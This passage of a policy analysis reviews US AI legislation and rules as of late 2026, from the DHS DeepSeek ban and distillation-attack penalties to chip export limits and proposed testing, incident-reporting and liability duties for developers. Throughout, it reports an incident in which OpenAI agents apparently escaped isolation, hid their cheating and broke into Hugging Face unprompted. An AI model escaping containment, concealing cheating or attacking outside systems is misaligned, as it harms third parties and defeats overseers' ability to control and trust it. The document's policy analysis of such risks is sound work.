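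CISA decides whether an agency gets an exception. Agencies had 60 days from the date of the order to request one, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). The deadline was 22 September, four weeks before the public could read the order, so a supplier may have had no chance to ask its agency to apply. Members could ask CISA how many requests it received and how many it granted.

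DHS gave reasons that fit DeepSeek's own app much better than a downloaded copy of its model. It cited servers in China, the personal data DeepSeek collects when people open accounts, and the risk that prompts could reach the Chinese government. Its evidence of security flaws included research on DeepSeek's iPhone app. Yet the ban also requires agencies to remove copies of the model that they run on their own servers. DHS also warned that the models themselves might contain malware, which is a reason to ban downloaded copies too. A blanket rule is also easier to enforce than one that depends on how each supplier hosts its model.

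CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* notes that DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer the order names. An agency can still use Moonshot's Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen unless another rule forbids it. To cover them, the council would have to repeat the process for each company.

### Two bills on government use

The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act dates from February 2025 and resembles the law that took TikTok off federal phones. It would have the Office of Management and Budget tell agencies to remove the DeepSeek app and any successor. It was still a bill in October 2026, when NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems* mentioned it among earlier attempts to restrict the company. The DHS order now does much of what the bill would do, but a future secretary could withdraw it, whereas only Congress can repeal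 a statute.

The U.S. Senate's *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025), introduced by Republican Rick Scott and Democrat Gary Peters, covers more developers. The Federal Acquisition Security Council would have 60 days to list any AI produced or developed by a foreign adversary, a term that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The bill also applies to companies in which owners from those countries hold at least 20 percent. Agencies would then "review and consider" excluding or removing the listed AI, which is weaker than a ban. They could make exceptions for research, testing, counterterrorism and counterintelligence, or to protect critical work.

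The bill has drafting problems. It defines a foreign adversary as a country, not a company, and its definitions cover only the section on agencies, which leaves them out of the section that creates the list. Agencies would have to act within 90 days, but the public might not see the list for 180 days, so a supplier could lose a sale before learning why.

The House version was still in the Oversight Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *No Adversarial AI Act*. In 2025, Illinois Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi had proposed adding the same rules to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8*).

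Both versions focus on who provides the AI. An older bill, described in ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions Act of 2024* (2024), would have listed any AI product that uses software developed by a "foreign person of concern". That wording could cover an American product that contains a Chinese model, if the law treats model weights as software. It could also cover products that contain a few lines of harmless Chinese code.

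### Origin records and company disclosure

The House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee recommended an AI bill of materials to help trace renamed models. A useful record would list each original model, its version, its developer and where the company got the file, along with any later training and who did it. The record for Cursor's Composer 2 would list Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the original model, followed by Anysphere's own training.

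Such a record is harder to check than to write. A cryptographic hash proves which file a company downloaded, but retraining changes the weights, so the hash no longer matches. An investigator with both sets of weights can often still tell that one model was built from the other, because light retraining leaves most of the numbers close to their original values. A company that sells its model through an API doesn't give customers the weights, so the investigator would need an audit or a subpoena to get them. Comparing weights also wouldn't reveal the connection if the company had trained a new model from scratch on the Chinese model's answers.

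The government could use its contracts to require suppliers to record a model's origin, and penalise those who lie in these records. Outside government contracts, the FTC could act against a company that deceives its customers about a model's origin. Unless Congress requires disclosure, however, it is harder to punish a company that simply does not disclose the origin.

The Trump administration was considering a disclosure rule in November. Whoever drafts it will have to decide who reports, to whom, and how far down the supply chain the duty extends. If companies report only the models they run themselves, DoorDash would have to declare its use of Kimi, but a hospital using software written with Cursor would have nothing to report. The rule should also require companies to name the original model however much they have changed it, because that is simpler than deciding how much retraining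 turns a Chinese model into an American one.

### Penalties for illicit distillation

The main bill on distillation is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it with John Moolenaar on 15 April. The Foreign Affairs Committee held its drafting session on 22 April and approved the bill 43–0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). Neither chamber appears to have voted on it since, and on 15 November Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged Congress to pass it. The committee amended the bill, so some details of the April text may have changed.

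The April text covers only American-owned closed models. It defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting such a model's abilities without authorisation, in order to build or improve another model, in any of three ways:

- getting round technical, contractual or geographic access controls
- using false or unauthorised credentials
- breaking terms of service that specifically forbid using the model's answers to train another model.

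Officials could infer the purpose from the number, pattern and timing of the queries. They would then work through these steps:

1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the State Department and other agencies identify who has carried out attacks and who sold them access to accounts.
2. Within 210 days, the Commerce Department reports the findings to Congress.
3. The State Department publishes the attackers' names for up to five years.
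4. An interagency committee votes on whether to add attackers to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them.
5. The President may freeze their property in the United States.

The bill requires the vote in step 4 but does not require a listing. The vote also covers only attacks that officials identify after the first assessment, so DeepSeek, for example, could avoid a vote over its past distillation if it stopped in time. The President could still freeze its property.

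FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, says the bill would close a loophole in chip controls, because distillation lets Chinese companies get abilities they would otherwise need more chips to develop. This is a good argument for making distillation harder, but the bill might not make it much harder, because a developer could collect answers through a newly formed reseller that wasn't yet on the list.

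The administration can already put a company on the Entity List, but H.R. 8283 would at least make officials investigate the accusations and vote.

A narrower bipartisan bill from October would have NIST write guidance on distillation attacks and bring companies together on cyber defence (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

### Export controls on weights

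The Biden administration announced the first American control on model weights in January 2025, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI And Controls On Advanced Computing* (2025) explains that the control covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS would normally approve exports to 18 friendly countries and territories and refuse them elsewhere. The rule also reached closed models trained abroad if their developers had used certain American technology.

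Engineers estimate training operations with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This was below the threshold, but the rule would have exempted the model anyway because Meta had published its weights. BIS judged at the time that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. As a result, a developer with a model above the threshold would have needed a licence to send the weights to a customer in Brazil, but not to publish them.

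In May 2025, before companies had to meet most of the rule's requirements, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

The ENFORCE Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in May 2024, would have clarified that BIS could control exports of AI systems, but it never became law. In January 2025 Senator Hawley proposed going much further and banning both imports of Chinese AI and exports of American AI to China. Critics warned that his bill could make it a crime to download DeepSeek.

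Export law can do little to control published weights, because it generally exempts public files and nobody can recall the copies. It also doesn't cover an American's download of a Chinese model, because the file is entering the United States.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

BIS can still restrict the computing power that developers need to train their next model. American rules already limited sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could rent time on the same chips in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the interim rule that BIS released on 16 November to stop this.

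The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send covered chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The same applies to companies from Macau and other countries under American arms restrictions. To calculate a chip's score, engineers multiply its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each value it processes:

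Nvidia H100: about 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Running at 40 percent of their top speed for 16-bit values, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but about four days to do a smaller retraining job of 10^23 operations. The threshold therefore allows companies to adapt existing models but blocks them from training a frontier model from scratch.

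Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Suppliers must ask who their customers' customers are. The rule doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule also covers remote access used to train or supply models for Chinese companies, so they can't easily avoid it by having a foreign contractor do the training.

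A company could still hide who owns it, smuggle chips or use Chinese ones. It could also spread its work among unconnected data centres. Training one large model would then be much harder, because it needs fast links between chips, but running many copies of a finished model would not.

The legal basis is less certain. BIS had advised that renting out computing power fell outside export rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed more authority. The House passed that bill 369–22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. But National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS now says such rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023. A data-centre owner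 that relied on the earlier advice has reason to object. Congress could settle the matter for future rentals by passing the bill.

The annual defence bill may be the last chance to pass any of these proposals before January. The House passed its version 219–206 in July, but Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Lau and colleagues reported that the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive led members of both parties in November to seek stricter chip controls in the final bill.

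### A Chinese model under an American name

Suppose that in January 2027 an American company called Alder downloads Moonshot's Kimi K3, retrains it on its own programming examples and sells it through an API as Alder Code. It doesn't tell customers where the model came from. This would generally be legal if Alder followed Moonshot's licence and didn't lie about the model.

| Rule | Would it detect the origin? | Would it stop the sale? | What it would miss |
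|---|---|---|---|
| Federal order on DeepSeek | No, because contractors look only for DeepSeek | No | Every other Chinese developer, and sales outside government |
| No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act | No | No | Any product other than the DeepSeek app and its successors |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Only if an agency traced Alder Code back to a listed model | Probably not, because an American company provides it | Most renamed models |
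| AI bill of materials | Yes, if Alder fills it in honestly | Not by itself, though a customer could refuse to buy | A false or incomplete record |
| Company disclosure | Yes, if the duty covers Alder | No | Customers' own use, if they don't know what they bought |
| H.R. 8283 | No | No, because it targets foreign distillers | Americans who use a model built by distillation |
| Export control on weights | No | No | The download, which is an import of a published file |
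| Remote-access rule | No | No | Copies of models that already exist |

If Alder had started with a DeepSeek model and sold the result to a civilian agency, the DHS order would require the agency to remove it. But the agency would first have to learn that the product was based on a DeepSeek model. An origin record would therefore make the order much more effective, and the order would give suppliers a reason to keep accurate records.

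H.R. 8283 might affect Alder indirectly. If the President froze Moonshot's property, Alder could no longer lawfully pay Moonshot for a commercial licence. Adding Moonshot to the Entity List alone would restrict what Alder could send to Moonshot, but not what Alder could download. The remote-access rule might eventually prevent Moonshot from renting enough chips to train a better Kimi, which would leave Alder without one to download.

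Hawley's import ban would probably make Alder's download illegal, but the government would struggle to detect it. Alder could get the file from a server in Europe, and a search of its products for the word "Kimi" would find nothing.

### Cost, competition, research and speech

Origin rules would be hardest on small companies, which have fewer engineers to trace old components. Developers can easily record a model when they download it, so Congress could start with new products and give suppliers longer to trace old ones. Tiahrt (2026) argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that chip controls should stay out of the defence bill to avoid harming American industry. Nvidia and its suppliers would lose sales, but supporters of the controls accept that loss to slow Chinese military and AI development. BIS exempted some American companies from new licence requirements on chip shipments to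 five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, if the companies meet reporting rules.

The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a technology think tank, supports H.R. 8283 in general but objects on competition grounds that its definition of extraction relies too heavily on terms of service. Companies write those terms and can change them at any time, so OpenAI or Anthropic could help decide what the government punishes. The bill limits this a little by requiring terms that specifically prohibit training on a model's answers. Congress could remove most of the problem by punishing only companies that commit both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the bill, suggests this change and also calls for a public summary of the evidence against each company on the list.

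Researchers have reason to worry about the same definition. H.R. 8283 treats any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack as an "entity of concern", wherever they live. A safety researcher in Paris who trained a small model on Claude's answers, against Anthropic's terms, could fit that description just as a Chinese company does. The bill exempts training that the model's owner permits, but an owner could refuse permission to a researcher whose work it dislikes. Officials would be unlikely to sanction the researcher, but an explicit exemption for non-commercial safety research would be safer than relying on their judgment.

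The free-speech argument is strongest against a ban on publishing or downloading weights. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are harder to defend on that ground because people can't read them like code, and courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects them. The 1977 emergency-powers law that H.R. 8283 relies on could also limit sanctions, because it doesn't let the President block "informational materials". Federal judges cited that exception in 2020 when they stopped President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok.

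The other rules are easier to defend. The government has wide freedom to choose its own software, and courts often let it require companies to state plain facts about their products. Under H.R. 8283, helping people in China reach the internet to express themselves doesn't by itself make a service a "fraudulent account network provider."

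## Proposed duties on developers

None of the rules on a model's origin or export would have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI, an American company, built the models involved and had not released the more capable one. Some members of Congress therefore want to make developers test their systems, report failures or pay for the damage their agents do.

In September a bipartisan group of 10 House members asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. By early December none of the proposals below had become law.

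| Proposal | Trigger | Duty | Who is responsible | Penalty | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Developing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Join a federal testing programme and supply information | Energy Department | At least $1 million a day | Bill, in committee when last reported |
| AI incident reporting | Undecided | Tell the government about serious failures | Undecided | Undecided | Leading idea, no agreed text |
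| Outside audits | Undecided, but probably frontier development | Let independent evaluators check models and safeguards | Undecided | Undecided | Leading idea, no agreed text |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A worker reports an AI danger or security lapse | Don't retaliate | Labor Department, then the courts | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Bill, apparently not passed |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | An agent hacks, or its developer knows that it could | Use reasonable safeguards | Justice Department, state attorneys general and courts | Criminal penalties, damages and court orders | Bill, announced around 1 October |
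| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developing advanced AI or superintelligence | Pause the first and never build the second | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Up to 20 years in prison, or closure of the company | Bill, unveiled in September |
| White House accord | Signing it | Four layers of controls and audits | The companies | None | Signed on 29 September |

### Testing before release

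Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed their testing programme ten months before the break-in. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), it would work like this:

1. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Energy Department starts offering classified tests, including attempts by skilled attackers to get past a model's safeguards.
2. Developers must take part. If the department asks, they hand over code, training data or even the weights.
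3. The department gives each developer a report on the risks it found.
4. Within 360 days, the department recommends a permanent system of oversight to Congress, and updates its advice every year.
5. The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

The bill bars developers from releasing a model unless they take part in the testing. But it sets no pass mark, so a company that cooperates fully could release a model that the testers consider dangerous. The department could only warn the company and advise Congress.

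Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) still calls this a de facto regulatory scheme that would certainly grow into active regulation. But Congress would have to pass another law before the department could license anyone. The blog's criticism that the bill provides no new money is harder to answer, because the department would have to take staff and computing power from other work.

The threshold is also a crude measure of danger. By the usual formula, training a model with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, less than 4 percent of the threshold. Yet distillation might give such a model some of the hacking ability of a much larger one. The energy secretary could propose a better definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

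LegisLetter's *S. 2938* records no action on the bill after the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Blumenthal was still asking colleagues to support it at the hearing on 30 September 2026.

### Reporting incidents

Law professor Paul Ohm told the same hearing that current law doesn't require AI companies to report when someone hacks their frontier models or an adversary exploits them, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. But a California law that took effect in January 2026 does require large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. Most kinds of incident count only if someone is hurt or killed, or if a catastrophic risk comes about. One exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.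 That exception might cover OpenAI's agents, which hid their cheating, but the company's lawyers could dispute whether the risk was "materially" higher.

A federal rule requiring companies to report cyberattacks is nearly complete. CISA sent the final version to the White House on 1 October, and it was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*. Covered companies would have 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, the rule is expected to take effect in early 2027 and to cover most companies, except small businesses, in 16 sectors, including information technology.

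As proposed, this rule mainly applies to victims. It might have required Hugging Face to report the July attack and OpenAI to report the compromise of its own systems, but it doesn't clearly require a company to report what its agents did to somebody else.

A rule for AI developers would have to specify when the reporting period begins. With a 72-hour limit counted from the security alert of 27 June, OpenAI would have had to report by 30 June, 16 days before Hugging Face announced the break-in. If the period began only when the company "reasonably believes" an incident has occurred, as in the CISA rule, OpenAI could argue that it began much later. Congress could avoid that argument by requiring a short first report after a serious alert and letting the company correct it later.

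Companies worry that a rule requiring them to report incidents would create too much paperwork, and CISA received many comments asking for lighter duties. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines a loss-of-control incident broadly enough to include any system that "operates beyond the scope intended", which would cover a chatbot that gives tax advice on a cooking website. A narrower definition, limited to events such as an agent reaching an outside system or using a password without permission, would produce far fewer reports.

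A duty to report could also discourage companies from looking for security problems. The 2022 law behind the CISA rule partly addresses this by barring the use of the reports as evidence in court, but investigators would still have access to the underlying logs.

### The information-sharing law that expires on 11 December

An older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they voluntarily share signs of a cyberattack with the government or other companies. People often call the law CISA 2015, so it is easily confused with the agency CISA.

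The government's cyber information-sharing law first expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since extended it through short-term spending bills. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reported on 23 November that the law would expire again on 11 December.

Most members want to keep the cyber information-sharing law. The House Homeland Security Committee unanimously approved a bill to extend it to 2035, and Senator Gary Peters has two bipartisan bills that would do much the same. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee until January, has blocked a long extension. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he wants to add a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Peters accused him of confusing the law with the agency, which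 had angered Paul by trying to influence online content.

The House's version of the annual defence bill includes a provision that would extend the cyber sharing law by ten years and add a definition of AI. On 1 November, 35 business associations asked Congress to keep the provision in the bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. The Senate had not yet begun debating its own defence bill.

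It is unclear how much harm another lapse would do. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term law, but he thought the uncertainty had probably discouraged new organisations from joining in. He also wanted Congress to update the definitions to cover distillation attacks, which would help developers that are unsure what antitrust law lets them tell competitors.

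### Auditors and whistleblowers

A company's reports depend on what it notices and admits, so some people want outsiders to check. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports mandatory audits of all frontier developers. Its director of U.S. policy, Nat Purser, told the Associated Press that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, according to WPXI.

Congress would have to decide who chooses and pays the auditor. If the developer does both, the auditor has a reason to be lenient with a customer. Congress faced a similar problem after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and in 2002 it created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. No one inspects AI evaluators in this way. Developers can fairly object that few people are qualified to do the audits and that every outsider is another possible source of leaks. Starting the audits with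 the few companies that build the most capable models would ease both problems.

Employees often learn of problems before auditors do. In May 2025, Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect workers from retaliation for reporting a serious danger to public safety or a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology. Workers who faced retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and go to court if the department didn't decide within 180 days. Companies could not use confidentiality agreements to take these rights away.

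The bill protects reports to managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress, but not to the public. According to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation in September and said on X that the companies cared more about beating their rivals than about safety. The bill would not cover a post like his. Excluding public disclosures addresses the companies' main objection, that whistleblowers could publish trade secrets. A committee would also learn more from internal records than from a post.

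### Liability for what agents do

Hawley announced his liability bill in late September and found a Democratic partner, Chris Murphy of Connecticut. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes their AI Agent Accountability Act, which would apply the main federal hacking law to two groups:

- Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
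- Developers would be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and did not take reasonable safeguards against it.

Both could face criminal charges and civil claims. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could also ask a court to stop them. Murphy said the heads of big AI companies would have to develop AI responsibly "or face prison time".

RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares holding AI developers liable to making a car manufacturer pay when robbers use its car to get away. The comparison fits a criminal who misuses an ordinary product, but not the July attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI was running agents it had built and nobody had told them to attack. RedState also argues that heavy penalties would slow American companies in their race with China. Hawley expects companies to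 train their models more carefully if they know they will have to pay.

The criminal part of the bill needs more precise wording. It refers to an agent that recklessly causes damage, but software can't be reckless the way a person can. "Reason to know" is also a low standard for sending someone to prison. Legal experts in an October discussion, reported by Keith (2026) in *Panel*, warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent broke the law. Congress could keep the lower standard for damages and require proof of recklessness for prison.

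The panel also discussed compulsory insurance, modelled on the system Congress created for nuclear power in 1957. Insurers might require developers to improve their safeguards before selling them cover. But insurers would struggle to set prices because the technology changes quickly, and because a weakness shared by different companies' systems could lead to many claims at once.

Hawley introduced a second liability bill, the AI LEAD Act, with Democrat Dick Durbin. It would let people harmed by an AI system bring product-liability claims in federal court, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*.

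### A ban on superintelligence and a pause until there are rules

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the most far-reaching bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence writes safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

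The department would monitor models throughout development and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands or launching unauthorised cyberattacks. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, a company that broke the ban could be forced to dissolve, a penalty the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

Several employees of leading developers endorsed the bill. In an Associated Press poll that September, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", though that doesn't mean they would support a halt.

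Opponents object that China would keep developing advanced AI during an American pause. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop other countries from building superintelligence, but the pause would take effect whether or not other countries had agreed. Supporters reply that winning the race is worth little if nobody can control the result. Sanders compares the companies to drivers racing towards a cliff who need to brake, not just slow down a little, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

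The pause also has no fixed end. It would last until Congress funded a new department, the Senate confirmed someone to run it, and its staff wrote the rules. A senator who opposed AI could prolong the pause by delaying any of these steps. The sponsors could add a deadline, though companies might then wait for the deadline to pass.

On 29 September President Trump gave the government 60 days to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence", the term he now prefers for AI in general. That definition could cover ordinary chatbots, so Sanders and Casar would be wise to keep their own.

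### The White House accord and OpenAI's call for national rules

Trump signed the voluntary accord with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight that each company agreed to set up:

1. Controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
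3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the results and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

The administration defends this approach partly as a way to keep the US lead over China. Trump said in May that he had put off an earlier AI order because he didn't want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead", as Fortune (2026) reported. Supporters can also point out that the companies signed in an afternoon, while Congress has failed for years to pass even narrow technology bills. A Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI and safeguards in 2024, but Congress did little in response.

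The companies that joined the White House AI accord set no deadlines, chose no common auditor or testing method, and did not promise to publish what the auditors find, so outsiders can't tell how fast the accord is working. The signatories did acknowledge that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

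OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements on 9 September, Reuters reported. Three weeks later, a spokesperson told Roll Call that the company wanted federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar".

Hawley distrusts such offers and accuses AI companies of wanting to write their own rules and get an antitrust exemption so they can cooperate. "No to them colluding any further," he said at the September hearing, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He has a point, because large developers can afford to comply with rules that might put a small competitor out of business, and under the accord the six companies will meet regularly to set standards. But a rule isn't bad just because OpenAI has an interest in it. A committee could ask OpenAI which of the pending bills it supports and whether it would accept a duty to report incidents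 like the one in July.

### Should federal law replace state law?

The companies' support for national rules is connected to a dispute over state AI laws. California already regulates frontier developers, and other states are passing their own AI laws. Many developers want Congress to replace these laws with one standard, because a company can't easily build a different model for each state. A single standard would also reduce small companies' legal costs.

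Opponents reply that the states are doing most of the enforcing. California's attorney general subpoenaed and then sued OpenAI over the break-in, while Congress had issued no public subpoenas. If Congress displaced state laws before passing a strong federal law, developers could end up with fewer duties than they have now.

Congress rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He can't repeal those laws himself, because only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress gave it, can override a valid state law. Sen. Chris Murphy's office announced a Democratic bill to reverse Trump's action, with versions in both chambers.

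A compromise could set one national standard for technical matters such as testing, and leave states free to enforce consumer protection and injury law. The Hawley–Murphy bill would let state attorneys general enforce a federal rule. States could also keep the power to set stricter rules than the federal ones, but developers would then still face rules that differ from state to state. As of December, lawmakers had not agreed on any of these options.

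### What each proposal would have done in July

Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation told the October panel that the agents' behaviour developed over several weeks of training. A duty that began only at release would have come too late, and one limited to formal evaluations might have missed the early signs.

| Proposal | Before the break-in | During it | Afterwards | Covers an unreleased model? |
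|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | OpenAI gives the Energy Department information and may get advice on containing its models | No duty to report or stop | The department can ask for more | Probably, if OpenAI was developing it to sell |
| AI incident reporting | Reports of earlier escapes, from May | A first report soon after an alert | A full account, including what the agents took | Only if Congress includes internal use |
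| Outside audits | A check on how OpenAI isolates its agents | An evaluator inside the company might see the alerts | A review of the whole period | Only if Congress includes internal use |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Engineers can report weak isolation | They can report ignored alerts | They can take records to Congress | Yes |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | A strong reason to improve safeguards | A court could order OpenAI to stop | Prosecution and claims for damages | Yes, because harm is enough |
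| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | OpenAI stops developing advanced models | Nothing, if OpenAI obeyed | Penalties if it did not | Yes |
| White House accord | OpenAI promises controls against hacking | Its internal team should fix the problem | The board hears, but the public may not | Yes, because it includes training |

The pause is the only proposal that would probably have prevented the break-in, because it would have stopped work on the models involved. It would also have stopped all the useful research the same companies were doing. An incident rule would have been much less disruptive, and a report on 30 June would have given the government a chance to ask why the evaluations were still running. But the government could not have forced OpenAI to stop them unless Congress had also given an agency that power.

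Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, OpenAI could hardly have denied knowing that its agents could hack, because it was testing that ability. The case would have depended on whether its safeguards were reasonable. Even if the bill is enacted, prosecutors could not use it against OpenAI for what happened in July, because the Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were not crimes at the time.

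### A developer that can't recall its model

These duties work differently once the weights are public. Suppose Mistral learns in January 2027 that criminals have modified Mistral Large 4 so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and are using it to break into American hospitals. Mistral can't switch off the criminals' copies, and it has no logs of what those copies do.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill counts publishing a model as deploying it, so Mistral would have had to join the testing programme before publishing its model if the model's training exceeded the threshold. The tests would have been most useful at that stage, though a bad result would not have prevented publication. The bill also covers anyone who "substantially modifies" such a model. An American start-up that retrained it could be required to give the Energy Department information about training data the start-up had never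 seen.

Mistral could report the hospital attacks only if somebody told it about them. Congress could instead require open-weight developers to report dangerous abilities they discover after publication, warn users, and ask sites such as Hugging Face to stop offering the model. This would slow new downloads, but the criminals would keep their copies. Auditors could study the published model as much as they liked but could no longer affect the decision to publish it, which is the opposite of the problem they would have at OpenAI.

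Liability is the hardest to apply. The members of the October panel said it was difficult to assign blame when several people had modified an open-source model. A court applying the Hawley–Murphy bill would also have to decide whether refusals that anyone can remove are a "reasonable" safeguard. If they are not, publishing any model that is good at hacking could expose its developer to prosecution, which would come close to banning such models. Otherwise, a developer could publish almost anything after a little refusal training.

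Congress could avoid both outcomes by judging the developer on whether, before publication, it tested altered copies of its model, compared the results with those of models already available, and gave the makers of vulnerable software time to fix their flaws. Only a developer that had taken these steps would have a defence if a stranger misused its model.

Sanders and Casar's proposal would stop new advanced models but couldn't remove existing ones. Its definition of superintelligence includes AI that people can "easily" modify to reach the banned level, so a developer would have to consider what others might do with its weights. The new department would also have to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which it could do in OpenAI's data centres but not on every computer holding a downloaded copy.
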